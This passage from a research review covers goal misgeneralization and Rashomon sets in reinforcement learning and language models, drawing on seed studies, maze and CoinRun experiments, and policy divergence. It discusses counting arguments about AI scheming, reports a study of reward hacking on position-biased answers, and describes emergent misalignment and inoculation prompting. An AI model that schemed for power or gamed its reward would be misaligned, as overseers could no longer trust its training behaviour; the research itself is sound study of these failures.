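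Most of the regret-based methods needed a minimum share of distinguishing levels to work, because an adversary cannot keep levels it never encounters. But when Abdel Sadek and colleagues let ACCEL's edits move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, the method prevented misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original mix. In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization. An agent rarely gets a high return by chance when there are few chests, so the estimate of the best return was too low and the adversary failed to select the levels that mattered.

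Abdel Sadek and colleagues also placed the cheese in 122 different cells of one maze and found positions where agents from some methods still failed. Those agents had large regret in some levels, so training had not produced the near-minimax policies that Theorem 2 covers.

Longer training helped domain randomization a little. In Cheese on a Dish with 0.1 per cent distinguishing levels, agents gradually stopped misgeneralizing after 200 million steps, which fits the idea that more training lowers ε. With still fewer distinguishing levels, domain randomization did worse after 1,500 million steps than most regret-based methods did after 200 million.

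A change to what the agent observes can make a possible failure more likely. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, and in the main experiments six of these grids marked the dish while only one marked the cheese. In another experiment, a single grid marked the dish, and even domain randomization was fairly robust at small shares. The extra dish grids made domain randomization much more likely to produce dish-seeking agents, but they did not change the reward or the mazes. A dish-seeking policy therefore had the same shortfall in both cases and belonged to the set at the same tolerances.

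### Noisy labels and coinciding features

In prediction, noise is one reason Rashomon sets are large. In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) attribute this partly to the analyst's decisions. Random errors in the labels make a model's loss more variable, which tends to widen the gap between its performance on training data and on new data. An analyst who sees this gap in validation switches to a simpler class of models, such as shallower decision trees. In the simpler class, a larger fraction of the models performs nearly as well as the best one. They observed this larger fraction in 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions.

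Label noise also reduces the differences between models directly. If each yes-or-no label has a probability ρ of being wrong, a classifier with a true error rate e has an expected measured error rate of

ρ + (1 − 2ρ)e.

Suppose two classifiers have true error rates of 0.10 and 0.16. With ρ = 0.2, their measured rates are 0.26 and 0.296, so the gap falls from 0.06 to 0.036. If the first classifier is the best in its class, the second now belongs to the Rashomon set at a tolerance of 0.05, although neither classifier has changed. Semenova and colleagues also found that the predictions of models in the Rashomon set tend to differ more from one another as label noise increases.

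Goals can be hard to distinguish even without noise. The two CoinRun goals were indistinguishable in training because the coin always lay at the end of the level. With enough cases, an analyst could detect the gap of 0.036 between the noisy classifiers and use a smaller tolerance. But the gap between the CoinRun goals was zero, and more levels from the same generator would leave it at zero. If a share α of the levels has the coin elsewhere, the shortfall is still αℓ in a larger sample, because the proportion of such levels stays the same. Changing that proportion would help, as when Langosco and colleagues moved the coin in 2 per cent of CoinRun levels.

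Features that coincide can enlarge Rashomon sets in prediction too. In their earlier study of Rashomon volumes, Semenova and colleagues show that in least-squares regression the size of the set depends on the input features and not on the values to be predicted. Suppose two features are equal except in 2 per cent of cases, where they differ by 1, and the best model has a weight of 1 on the first feature and 0 on the second. Swapping the weights changes the prediction by 1 in those cases, which raises the mean squared error by 0.02. Like the proxy policy, the second model is in the set at a tolerance of 0.05 but not at 0.01. If the features were always equal, both models would be in the set at any tolerance.

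So prediction and goals differ in degree. In real data sets, reportedly between 8 and 38.5 per cent of labels are wrong, whereas a game such as CoinRun computes its reward without error. When the reward comes from human judgements, noise could matter for goals too.

### Size depends on a measure

It is natural to ask how large the set of fitting goals is, but the definition of a Rashomon set does not include a way to measure it. Semenova and colleagues add a prior, which assigns a weight to each part of the model class F. The Rashomon volume V is the total weight of the models in the set, and the Rashomon ratio is this volume as a share of the whole class:

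Rashomon ratio = V(R(F, ε)) / V(F).

For a finite class with equal weights, the ratio is the fraction of models in the set. In the corridor, 128 of the 1,024 policies earned the full training return, so the ratio at zero tolerance is 0.125. The ratio never falls as ε grows, and it reaches 1 once ε is large enough to include every policy. Semenova and colleagues let practitioners choose a measure that suits the problem.

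With reward functions, the share of fitting goals that lead to a given behavior can depend on how one spreads probability over those goals. Suppose an agent in the corridor has a mixed goal that gives weight w to the coin and 1 − w to the right end, with w anywhere from 0 to 1. In training, the coin is at the right end, in cell 5, so every such goal gives a reward of 1 there and has no shortfall. When the coin is in cell 1, going left from the start is worth 9w and going right is worth 9(1 − w), so the agent goes to the coin if w is above one half. The share of fitting goals that lead to the coin is therefore the probability assigned to values of w above one half.

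| How to draw a goal | Share of goals that lead to the coin |
|---|---|
| Draw w evenly between 0 and 1 | 50% |
| Draw v evenly between 0 and 1 and set w = v² | 29% |
| Draw v evenly between 0 and 1 and set w = √v | 75% |

All three rows cover the same goals, all of which fit the training data perfectly. A finite list of goals would not avoid the problem, because someone would have to decide whether "reach the right end" and "reach the tall wall" are one entry or two.

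A more useful measure would reflect how training works, for example by weighting each goal by the volume of parameter space that produces it. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* conjectures that simple goals occupy more of this space because they require fewer parameters to have particular values, so training is more likely to find them. In CoinRun, going to the end of the level might be simpler than picking up the coin and then going to the end.

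In a hypothetical network with three parameters, each between 0 and 1, a simple goal fixes one parameter and so corresponds to a flat surface, while a complex goal fixes two and corresponds to a line. If any parameters within a distance of 0.1 of the surface or line still perform well enough, the surface becomes a slab with a volume of about 0.2 and the line becomes a tube with a volume of about 0.03, so the slab is about six times as large. If the distance shrinks to 0.01, the slab is about 64 times as large. A smaller tolerance would therefore favour the simple goal more strongly, whether or not it was the intended one.

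The conjecture was proposed as a guess in a discussion, and no experiments support it. A comment on it suggests that the order in which a network learns things may matter more than the final volumes.

Even a good measure of a Rashomon set's size would not show how much its members differ. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 neural networks and varied one source of randomness at a time. Varying the starting weights often produced smaller Rashomon sets whose members' predictions differed more on individual cases. Varying the order of the training data, or which units the network randomly switched off during training, tended to produce larger sets with more consistent predictions. A large set of goals could likewise contain many that lead to almost the same behaviour.

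### The dispute over counting arguments

Some arguments about the risks of advanced AI nevertheless start from the number of possible goals. The online post *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives their general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and there is no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. Predictions based on Krakovna and Kramar's shutdown theorem have this form.

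The best-known dispute is about scheming, in which an AI system performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. Carlsmith (2023), in *The counting argument for scheming*, examines the argument that training is likely to produce schemers because many different goals would give a system a reason to scheme. The strict version of the argument is that training probably selects a schemer because more of the possible high-reward systems are schemers than not. Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version. There seem to be many ways to scheme and still get high reward, so without some account of why training would avoid them, the possibility deserves serious weight. In *Summing up "Scheming AIs"*, he suggests that taking the possibility seriously doesn't require assigning probability in proportion to the number of systems of each kind.

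Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject this way of arguing because it relies on the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to possibilities when there is no known reason to prefer one. The mixed goals in the corridor illustrate the problem, since three ways of applying the principle gave three different answers. They add that the same reasoning would predict severe overfitting, in which a model fits its training data but does badly on new data, because far more functions fit only the training data than fit both. Yet trained neural networks usually do well on new data. Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI system has goals separate from its behaviour.

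One response is that the strict counting argument fails, because a uniform prior over goals is a poor model of training, but the hazy version is still weak evidence. Another is that overfitting is rare today because researchers looked for methods that prevent it. Someone who knew none of those methods might have been right to expect overfitting, and perhaps the same is true of scheming now. Carlsmith replied that if there is evidence that training is biased against schemers, that bias would be worth arguing for directly, since the evidence could matter even to someone worried by a counting argument.

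The overfitting example is a strong objection to the strict version, because it shows that training does not pick evenly from the functions that fit. It is less reassuring about goals, because researchers usually check for overfitting with new data of the same kind. An agent that runs to the end of every CoinRun level would pass such a check perfectly as long as the coin stayed there. Good generalization in this sense therefore does not show which of two coinciding goals a network will learn. Evidence about the biases of training, such as the dish experiment, is more informative.

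## Experiments in which equal training performance hides different goals

Researchers can look for such biases by training the same network on the same task many times and changing only the random seed, which usually determines the network's initial weights and the order or choice of its training examples. If the trained networks do equally well in training but behave differently in new situations, the training procedure was underspecified.

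### Classifiers that differ only in the seed

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a widely used image-recognition network, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They then tested the copies on ordinary ImageNet photographs, artificially damaged versions of the same photographs, and ObjectNet, which shows familiar objects in varied settings.

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across copies |
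|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 points |

The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary photographs, but their accuracy varied more than 20 times as much on pixelated ones. Accuracy on ordinary photographs had no clear correlation with accuracy on damaged ones, so there is little reason to think a smaller tolerance ε would have removed much of the variation.

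On ObjectNet, overall accuracy varied little between copies, but two copies gave different answers for 50.9 per cent of the photographs on average, compared with 24.5 per cent for ordinary photographs of the same kinds of object. Part of this increase comes from the higher error rate, since two classifiers that are usually wrong can give different wrong answers. D'Amour and colleagues therefore tested whether accuracy varied more between copies than it would if errors fell on them at random. The variation was consistent with chance on ordinary photographs (p = 0.203) but too large to attribute to chance on ObjectNet (p = 0.002), so some copies were systematically better than others on ObjectNet.

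A repeat of the test used 30 copies of a larger network, all starting from the same pretrained weights and reaching 86.2 per cent accuracy on ordinary photographs. These copies disagreed less than the earlier ones, but they still disagreed on 25.3 per cent of ObjectNet images, compared with 9.4 per cent of comparable ordinary photographs. The performance of ten networks for diagnosing eye disease also varied more on images from a type of camera that was absent from training.

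### The first experiments with agents

The first experiments of this kind with agents date from 2022, and they mostly varied the training levels instead of the seed. Langosco and colleagues trained CoinRun agents, varying the share of training levels in which the coin was placed randomly. They recorded how often each agent died or got stuck, which is a capability failure, and how often it missed a randomly placed coin but reached the end of the level. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it, and larger shares helped further.

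An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. Even the agent trained with the coin always at the end of the level did slightly better than this baseline, so it may not have been completely indifferent to coins. But when Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten seeds in *Goal Misgeneralization*, their agents earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not. They also found that agents could learn to reach coins anywhere in a level even if the coin's position had varied only within the last 20 per cent of the level during training.

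Langosco and colleagues also tested whether the CoinRun agent was running towards the tall wall at the end of the level. They made the wall permeable, and the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, so "move right" describes its behaviour better than "move to the wall". However, training also produces a critic, a part of the network that estimates future reward and guides changes to the policy. The critic's estimates were highest just in front of the wall, and in a sample of 950 images, a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. The policy and the critic had learned different proxies from the same training.

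The amount of variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent with a piece of cheese always in the upper right corner, and it later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. They then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent improved, but it kept relying on the location until the region was quite large.

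In the original version of Keys and Chests, training levels had twice as many chests as keys. When Langosco and colleagues reversed the proportions, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Occasionally it got distracted by the keys it already held, which the game displays in a corner of the screen, and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach them.

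Shah and colleagues varied the length of training episodes instead. Their agent moves on a 14-by-14 grid that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 point each time a monster attacks it. A shield earns no points, but it destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The best policy is to collect shields while there are monsters and apples once the monsters are gone. Shah and colleagues trained agents on episodes of 25, 100 or 200 steps and tested all of them on 200 steps.

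Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so an agent that always puts shields first does well. After that, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters, and the two goals lead to different behavior. Agents trained on 25-step episodes continued to favor shields over apples after this point, while those trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200-step ones. The short episodes contained evidence for the intended goal, because the agents ate some apples and never received reward for a shield. The shield goal therefore resembles a member of a Rashomon set with a small positive tolerance, whereas the goals of reaching the coin and reaching the right-hand end had exactly equal training performance. The agents learned something between the two extremes, since they collected more apples than a pure shield-seeker would.

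One example in *Goal Misgeneralization* was an accidental discovery. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and in training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this partner with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and kept incurring penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. It scored far worse than an agent that moved at random.

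These experiments established that goal misgeneralization happens, but they are poor evidence of how often, because many of Shah and colleagues' examples were, as they acknowledge, designed to produce it. The experiments also provide little information about differences between seeds. Langosco and colleagues report only that the behaviour was consistent across seeds, and Shah and colleagues discarded the best and worst of their ten monster-game runs for each episode length and averaged the rest. In later work, the minimax-regret experiments of 2025 measured how rare the distinguishing levels can be before training fails, and a study of a second maze game examined differences between seeds.

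### A hundred agents for one maze

In their second maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. They then tested it in mazes with a red line and a yellow gem, so it had to choose between the familiar shape and the familiar colour. It chose the gem in 89 per cent of 102 trials, not counting those in which it had to cross the red line to reach the gem.

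Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, re-examined this result and found a flaw. The game shrinks each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent receives it. This erased the red line in about half the mazes but the gem in only about 20 per cent, so the agent often had no line to choose.

They built a simpler version with 5-by-5 mazes, no dead ends, and objects in pure colours that stay visible. A training run took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, so they could do many runs. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the seed, and ran each for 10 million steps to make sure they all converged. They then tested every agent on the same 1,000 new mazes, each containing two objects.

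Ramanauskas and Şimşek plotted each agent's preference against its capability, which separates agents that changed their target from agents that only became worse at reaching objects. The preference is the share of mazes in which the agent reached a given object before the other one. An agent on its way to one object steps on the other by accident about 20 per cent of the time, so they counted 80 per cent as a full preference. They measured capability by the average number of steps to an object, which was about 4 for a trained agent and 96 for one that moved at random.

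With a red line and a yellow gem, most of the 100 agents remained capable and strongly preferred the gem, as in the original experiment. Several were just as capable but had no preference. With a green line instead, most of the agents were still capable, but many preferred the line while others preferred the gem, even though all had been trained with the same procedure. With a blue line, some agents lost their capability.

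If the agents were choosing between colour and shape as such, red and green should not have produced different results. Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for the cause in how the network receives the image, which is as three separate grids, or channels, for red, green and blue. Yellow is a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line in either of those two channels, and nothing in training favours one over the other. Because the game's background textures were unevenly distributed among the channels, the researchers trained 100 new agents on a plain black background, where each object appears as follows.

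| Object | In the red channel | In the green channel |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (used in training) | Line | Line |
| Yellow gem | Gem | Gem |
| Red line | Line | Nothing |
| Green line | Nothing | Line |

An agent that uses only the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem and appears to prefer colour to shape. If the choice is instead between a green line and a yellow gem, the line looks to the agent exactly as the target did in training, so it would probably go to the line and appear to prefer shape to colour. An agent that uses only the red channel would do the reverse in both tests.

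The results on black backgrounds largely fit this explanation. The difference between the red-line and green-line tests mostly disappeared, as expected if the textures had caused it. When the agents had to choose between a red line and a green line, they split about evenly, and many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Ramanauskas and Şimşek then tested whether an agent's choice between the two lines, which indicates its channel, predicted its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The first choice accounted for 56 per cent of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a weaker relationship than they had expected.

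### Goals or perception

Whether these agents had different goals is debatable. If an agent's learned goal is whatever best describes its behaviour, they did, because one capably pursued lines in a test where another capably pursued gems. But both may have been following the same rule, "go to the object", with different ways of detecting it, just as a colour-blind person who picks unripe berries may still want ripe ones.

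Differences in which color channel agents use may not fully explain why their goals differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained another 100 agents on a red line against a black background, where only the red channel contains the target. Because the agents had no choice of channel, the researchers expected no misgeneralization. But when the agents had to choose between a yellow line and a red gem, both visible in the red channel, about half pursued the line and half the gem. The researchers could not explain this. Some agents trained on a red line seemed to avoid green and blue lines, perhaps because they mistook them for walls. Since yellow is partly green, the same mistake might have led some agents to avoid the yellow line, in which case the split would still be due to perception.

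One agent trained on a yellow line preferred the green line to the red line, and the red line to the yellow gem. A simple choice of channel does not explain this, because an agent that used only the green channel would see the gem but not the red line, so it should have gone to the gem. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that the agent had learned to value the shape of the line most and the colour green somewhat less. That would be closer to a goal, but this is one agent, and they did not examine its network to confirm the explanation.

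Most of the variation in this study thus seems to come from perception. The study is strong evidence that one training procedure can produce equally capable policies that act differently in new situations. It is weaker evidence about goals, because image classifiers that rely on different features differ in much the same way. The monster game avoids this problem. Its agents gathered both apples and shields in training, so they could evidently tell them apart, and episode length changed which they prioritized. A study of that game with a hundred seeds would test the comparison with Rashomon sets more directly.

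### One agent in 512

After noticing unusual agents in many of their plots, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 more to reach a white line on a black background. White appears in all three color channels, so agents can learn the task in more ways. They tested every agent on 11 pairs of objects, with 1,000 mazes for each pair, and searched the results using clustering and outlier detection.

Several kinds of behaviour occurred only once or twice in the sample. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly capable. Another did worse than random movement when both lines had only one of the three basic colours, but clearly preferred purple lines. Two agents did not prefer the white line they had trained on to a yellow one, as if they ignored the blue channel. Another agent had no colour preference and was highly capable in every test.

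Each agent's behaviour is fairly certain, because with 1,000 mazes per test the standard error of a measured preference is at most 1.6 percentage points. The frequency of a particular behaviour among agents is much less certain. If one agent in 512 shows it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 1 in 20,000 to about 1 in 90. Ramanauskas and Şimşek also had 22 measurements per agent and were looking for anything unusual, so they were likely to find some agent that was unique in some respect. The agent that preferred the white gem may simply have relied on the blue channel, which shows a white gem but not a yellow line.

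Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether the largest AI models could include similar outliers, so that a developer might get one by bad luck. Their experiment shows that such outliers can occur in a small network trained on a simple task. They concede that such an environment may be too uniform for an agent to learn a meaningful generalization, and that more complex agents might have a real preference between colour and shape.

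### Language models

Researchers have also run seed studies on language models. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained BERT, an early language model, five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times. On a test of which noun a pronoun refers to, every version scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. But how much such models relied on stereotypes about men's and women's professions varied substantially with the seed.

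The disagreements that Eisenstein and colleagues found between reward models can also arise when the models differ only in their random seed. Training a language model against one reward model pushes it towards answers that the reward model scores highly, which can create situations where that reward model disagrees with the others. In the monster game, too, the agent's success created the new situation.

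A language model can learn an unintended rule without any change to its weights. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, ten worked examples of simple sums. Each example had exactly two unknowns, and the model had to ask for their values before answering. Gopher did well on sums with one or three unknowns, but when there were none, it still asked a question first, such as "What's 6?".

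In *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train ten models from three families on 1,266 school mathematics problems, each turned into a multiple-choice question with four options. In one version of the training data the correct answer was always option A, and in the other its position varied. Both versions rewarded only correct answers. On the first version, a model that solved the problems would have earned the same reward as one that always chose A, just as the two CoinRun agents earned the same reward.

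The test consisted of 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions. After training with the answer in varied positions, the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B got about 67 per cent right and chose A about 33 per cent of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got about 26 per cent right, close to chance, and chose A about 99 per cent of the time. The same change in training lowered Llama 3.1-8B's accuracy from 82 to 31 per cent. The larger Qwen2.5 models, however, mostly still solved the problems after training with the same reward.

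Mishra and colleagues also had the models write out their reasoning before answering. In one case, a model correctly worked out that one juice box cost 2 dollars more than another, but then chose option A, which was 3 dollars. They counted the cases in which the final number in the reasoning was correct but the chosen option was wrong. They tested the models on 50 questions from other subjects and on a question about how to earn a living, with honest work and killing people as the two options. They then trained the affected models for another 200 steps with the correct answer in varied positions.

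| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Varied positions | Always at A | Always at A, then varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning, wrong option | 0.2% | 29% | 18% |
| Chooses A in other subjects | 24–32% | 72–80% | About 84% in two of three runs |
| Chooses killing when it is option A | 4% | 84% | 70% |
| Chooses killing when it is option B | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The last two rows show that the model followed the option's position rather than its content. However, the question about earning a living is a single prompt, and Qwen2.5-1.5B was by far the most affected model. Mishra and colleagues treat both this question and the set of 50 as only indicative.

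At least some of the time, these models worked out the correct number and then chose something else. Failure to detect the right target is therefore a poor explanation for their errors, unlike those of the maze agents. But "always choose A" may not be a goal, since it takes no skill to carry out and could be a fixed habit that exists alongside the ability to do mathematics.

The contrast between small and large models is also not an example of multiplicity within one Rashomon set, because a different architecture or starting model changes the class F from which training selects. The relevant comparison is between runs of the same model, and Mishra and colleagues had at most three seeds for this. Those runs still differed. After training with the answer at A, the share of correct reasoning with a wrong option in Llama 3.1-8B averaged 16 per cent, with a standard deviation of 11 points across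 seeds.

Developers can also influence which behaviour generalizes without changing the answers in the training data. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and in all capitals. The model then answered unrelated questions the same way. In another run, they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it for the test. This time the model answered in English, though still often in capitals. When they instead used an instruction to write in capitals, the model answered in Spanish with almost no capitals.

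Without the added instruction, a model can fit the Spanish answers by always writing Spanish, or by writing Spanish only for mathematics questions. With the instruction, it can also fit them by writing Spanish when told to, which is close to what it did before fine-tuning. Tan and colleagues offer a similar account, in which the instruction makes the Spanish answers less surprising, so there is less pressure to change the model's behaviour in general. A model that always writes Spanish fits the answers equally well in both runs, but the instruction changes which of the well-fitting models training is likely to reach.

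The method also worked on a more harmful trait, emergent misalignment, in which models fine-tuned to write insecure code sometimes begin to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. When Tan and colleagues added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training examples, the models still learned to write insecure code but gave far fewer malicious answers on other subjects. A similar-looking instruction that did not mention the flaw in the code had no such effect, so the meaning of the instruction evidently matters.

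The trait doesn't disappear entirely, since some instructions at test time still brought out malicious answers. This suggests that the models had learned to behave maliciously only in certain contexts. Tan and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates given answers, so their results do not directly cover agents that learn from reward. They also trained the inoculated and ordinary models on different inputs, so the models do not strictly belong to the same Rashomon set.

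### What repeated training cannot show

A seed study samples the models that a training procedure returns, but the Rashomon set may contain many others that the procedure rarely or never returns. D'Amour and colleagues therefore call their method a conservative indicator rather than an exhaustive exploration of the near-best models. If the sampled models disagree about a case, so do models in the Rashomon set, but models in the set may disagree even when all the sampled ones agree.

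In CoinRun, agents trained with the coin at the end of the level behaved consistently across seeds, so a study of those seeds alone would have found little sign of several goals. Langosco and colleagues got agents that seek the coin only by changing the training levels so that some coins were moved. If these agents do about as well on levels with the coin at the end, they also belong to the Rashomon set for the original training, even though that training did not produce them.

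Sample size matters as well. If one agent in 512 has some unusual goal, a study of 100 agents has an 82 per cent chance of missing it. The frequencies in a sample also depend on how the procedure chooses its starting point. D'Amour and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model of an epidemic. Early on, the number of infections grows at a rate of

β − 1/D,

where β is the rate of transmission and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. The early data determine only this difference. With β = 0.3 and D = 10 the growth rate is 0.2, and with β = 0.7 and D = 2 it is also 0.2. But in the first case about 30 per cent of the population is infected at the peak, and in the second less than 5 per cent. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model to early data, the forecast depended on the value of D from which the fitting program started, and a different way of drawing the starting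 values gave a different spread of forecasts. In the same way, another method of setting initial weights might change the share of maze agents that use the green channel.

In Ramanauskas and Şimşek's experiments, the seed determined both the initial weights and the training mazes, so the agents did not all learn from exactly the same data. A Rashomon set is defined for a fixed dataset, whereas some of the variation between these agents may have come from differences in their training mazes.

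The choice of tests also limits what a seed study can find. D'Amour and colleagues mathematically analyzed pairs of very wide networks that had the same error on ordinary data but different random weights. For either network, some small shift of the inputs roughly triples its error and barely affects the other's. Two networks can therefore perform alike on every test a researcher has thought of and still differ on another.

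Training the largest AI models with even a few different seeds is too expensive. Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider such experiments infeasible and warn that an explanation of one trained model's behaviour might not hold if the developer retrained it with a different seed.

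## Rashomon sets of policies that act over many steps

D'Amour and colleagues could show all 50 of their image classifiers the same photographs, because a classifier's answer to one photograph doesn't affect which photograph comes next. An agent's actions, however, partly determine the cases it faces later. Two maze agents that start in the same cell may soon be in different parts of the maze, and from then on they face different cases. This makes a Rashomon set of policies different from one of classifiers, even before considering the policies' goals.

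### How small disagreements grow

Suppose two policies have a 1 per cent chance of choosing different actions at each step. The chance that they agree throughout a run of T steps is 0.99ᵀ, which is about 0.37 for 100 steps. In a run of that length, they will usually choose different actions at least once.

| Chance of disagreeing at each step | Agree for 10 steps | Agree for 100 steps | Agree for 1,000 steps |
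|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) contains the formal condition behind this calculation. If two policies run side by side and, in every state, choose different actions with probability at most p, they agree for T steps with probability at least (1 − p)ᵀ. A disagreement rate that only averages 1 per cent would not be enough to give the figures in the table. For example, two policies that disagreed at every step in 1 per cent of runs and never in the others would agree throughout 99 per cent of runs.

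The first disagreement can also make later ones more likely, because it may take an agent into states where it has had little practice. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied this effect in programs that learn to copy an expert's actions. Suppose a run has T steps, each step costs between 0 and 1, and the learner chooses a different action from the expert in a share e of the states that the expert visits. Their bound is

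learner's total cost ≤ expert's total cost + T²e.

The square comes from the worst case, in which all the learner's errors fall on the first step. If its average error rate over T steps is e, the learner then goes wrong on the first step with probability Te. If it never recovers, it can lose up to 1 at each of the T steps, so its expected loss can reach Te × T, or T²e. With 100 steps and an error rate of 0.001, the learner has a 10 per cent chance of losing 100, an average loss of 10. A classifier with the same error rate would make an average of 0.1 errors in 100 separate cases. At an error rate of 0.01, the bound allows an extra loss of 100, which is the most any run can lose, so it provides no guarantee.

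In some problems the extra cost does grow quadratically, but in many it grows more slowly. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, prove a better bound for a learner whose error rate is e in the states it visits. If a wrong action adds at most u to the cost of a run that the expert then completes, the learner's extra cost is at most uTe. With u = 2 and the same numbers as before, this bound is 0.2 instead of 10. To get a low error rate in the states the learner visits, they let it act, ask the expert what it would have done in those states, and retrain the learner on all the data collected so far. This method did better than earlier ones in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros.

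Agents that learn from reward also train in states their own actions lead to, so in the training environment they are closer to the second case. A new environment changes those states, so an error rate from training may no longer apply.

### Good policies can disagree almost everywhere

Marx and colleagues' limit on how much near-best classifiers can disagree does not apply to policies, because several actions can be equally good in the same state.

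An agent on an 8-by-8 grid must get from the top-left corner to the bottom-right corner in as few moves as possible. One policy goes right until it reaches the edge and then goes down. Another goes down to the bottom edge and then right. Both are optimal, but they choose different moves in 49 of the 63 cells where a move is needed, and their paths share only the start and end cells.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran two strong algorithms ten times each on 18 simulated control tasks. Returns were high, but the policies from separate runs chose very different actions. In a task where a simulated cheetah has to run, one agent started with a small hop, another walked at first, and a third started with a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump.

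Hussing and colleagues reduced these differences by changing the training. Each agent learns two estimates of how good every action is, and their method makes the policy more random wherever the two estimates disagree. Until the estimates settle, separate runs choose actions almost at random, which keeps their policies similar. Divergence between runs fell by about two orders of magnitude. A moderate setting did not lower return, while the strictest setting lowered it by about 5 per cent for one algorithm and more than 10 per cent for the other. All the cheetah agents now began with a wide jump. Training now produces a narrower selection of the policies that do well at the task, although the full set of such policies is unchanged.

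Older work studies which actions can be permitted without losing much return. In *Non-Deterministic Policies in Markovian Decision Processes*, Milani Fard and Pineau (2014) wanted to give doctors a choice of treatments instead of a single instruction. They assign each state a set of acceptable actions and require that even the worst series of choices from these sets achieves at least 1 − ε times the best possible return. In small random environments, several actions per state were acceptable even when ε was a few per cent.

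However, we cannot decide which actions are acceptable one state at a time. Suppose a task has two steps, and the best action earns 50 at each. The alternative earns 46 at the first step and 48 at the second. With ε = 0.05, a policy must earn at least 95 of a possible 100. A policy that takes the alternative only at the first step earns 96, and one that takes it only at the second earns 98, but one that takes it at both earns 94. Milani Fard and Pineau give a similar example, in which two collections of acceptable actions each satisfy the requirement but their union does not.

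How much an action reduces a policy's return depends on what the policy does next. A path along a cliff edge may be the best route for an agent that walks steadily and a terrible one for an agent that sometimes stumbles. Like a policy's mistakes, a classifier's errors all count against one tolerance, but an error on one case adds the same amount to the average whatever the classifier does on the others.

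### Identical behaviour, different networks

Gross and colleagues require all policies in a Rashomon set to behave identically, so they do not need to compare different behaviours. The policies learned from the same data and differ only internally. Two of the same researchers had used the usual definition, which allows a tolerance, in *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025), a study of models that predict driving actions. The paper notes that researchers tend to tailor the definition to their purpose.

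When outcomes depend partly on chance, a few runs cannot establish that two policies behave identically. Gross and colleagues therefore used a model checker, a program that explores every possible outcome. Starting from the initial state, it gets the policy's action, adds every state that could follow, and repeats this for each new state until there are none left. This produces a Markov chain, which contains all the states the policy can reach and the probability of each transition between them. If two policies have the same chain, observing their behavior in that environment cannot distinguish them.

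The environment was a small game in which a taxi must complete a set number of jobs before it runs out of fuel. After the first job, each new passenger appears at random at one of four places. The model checker computed an optimal policy for five jobs, and Gross and colleagues trained 100 neural networks to copy that policy's action in every state, changing only the random seed between networks.

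The networks fell into ten groups by behaviour. All 82 networks in the largest group were certain to complete five jobs. The other 18 could fail, and some never completed all five. A perfect copy of the optimal policy would have succeeded, so each of these 18 must have chosen a different action in at least one state it reached. A few such errors could have been enough to cause failure, but Gross and colleagues do not report how many there were.

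Gross and colleagues then ranked the ten inputs to each successful network by how strongly each input affected the network's choices. The rankings differed, with some networks, for example, relying more on the fuel level than on the taxi's horizontal position and others doing the reverse. They took five policies with different rankings and gave them longer tasks. The table gives each policy's probability of completing all the jobs.

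| Policy | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs | 9 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
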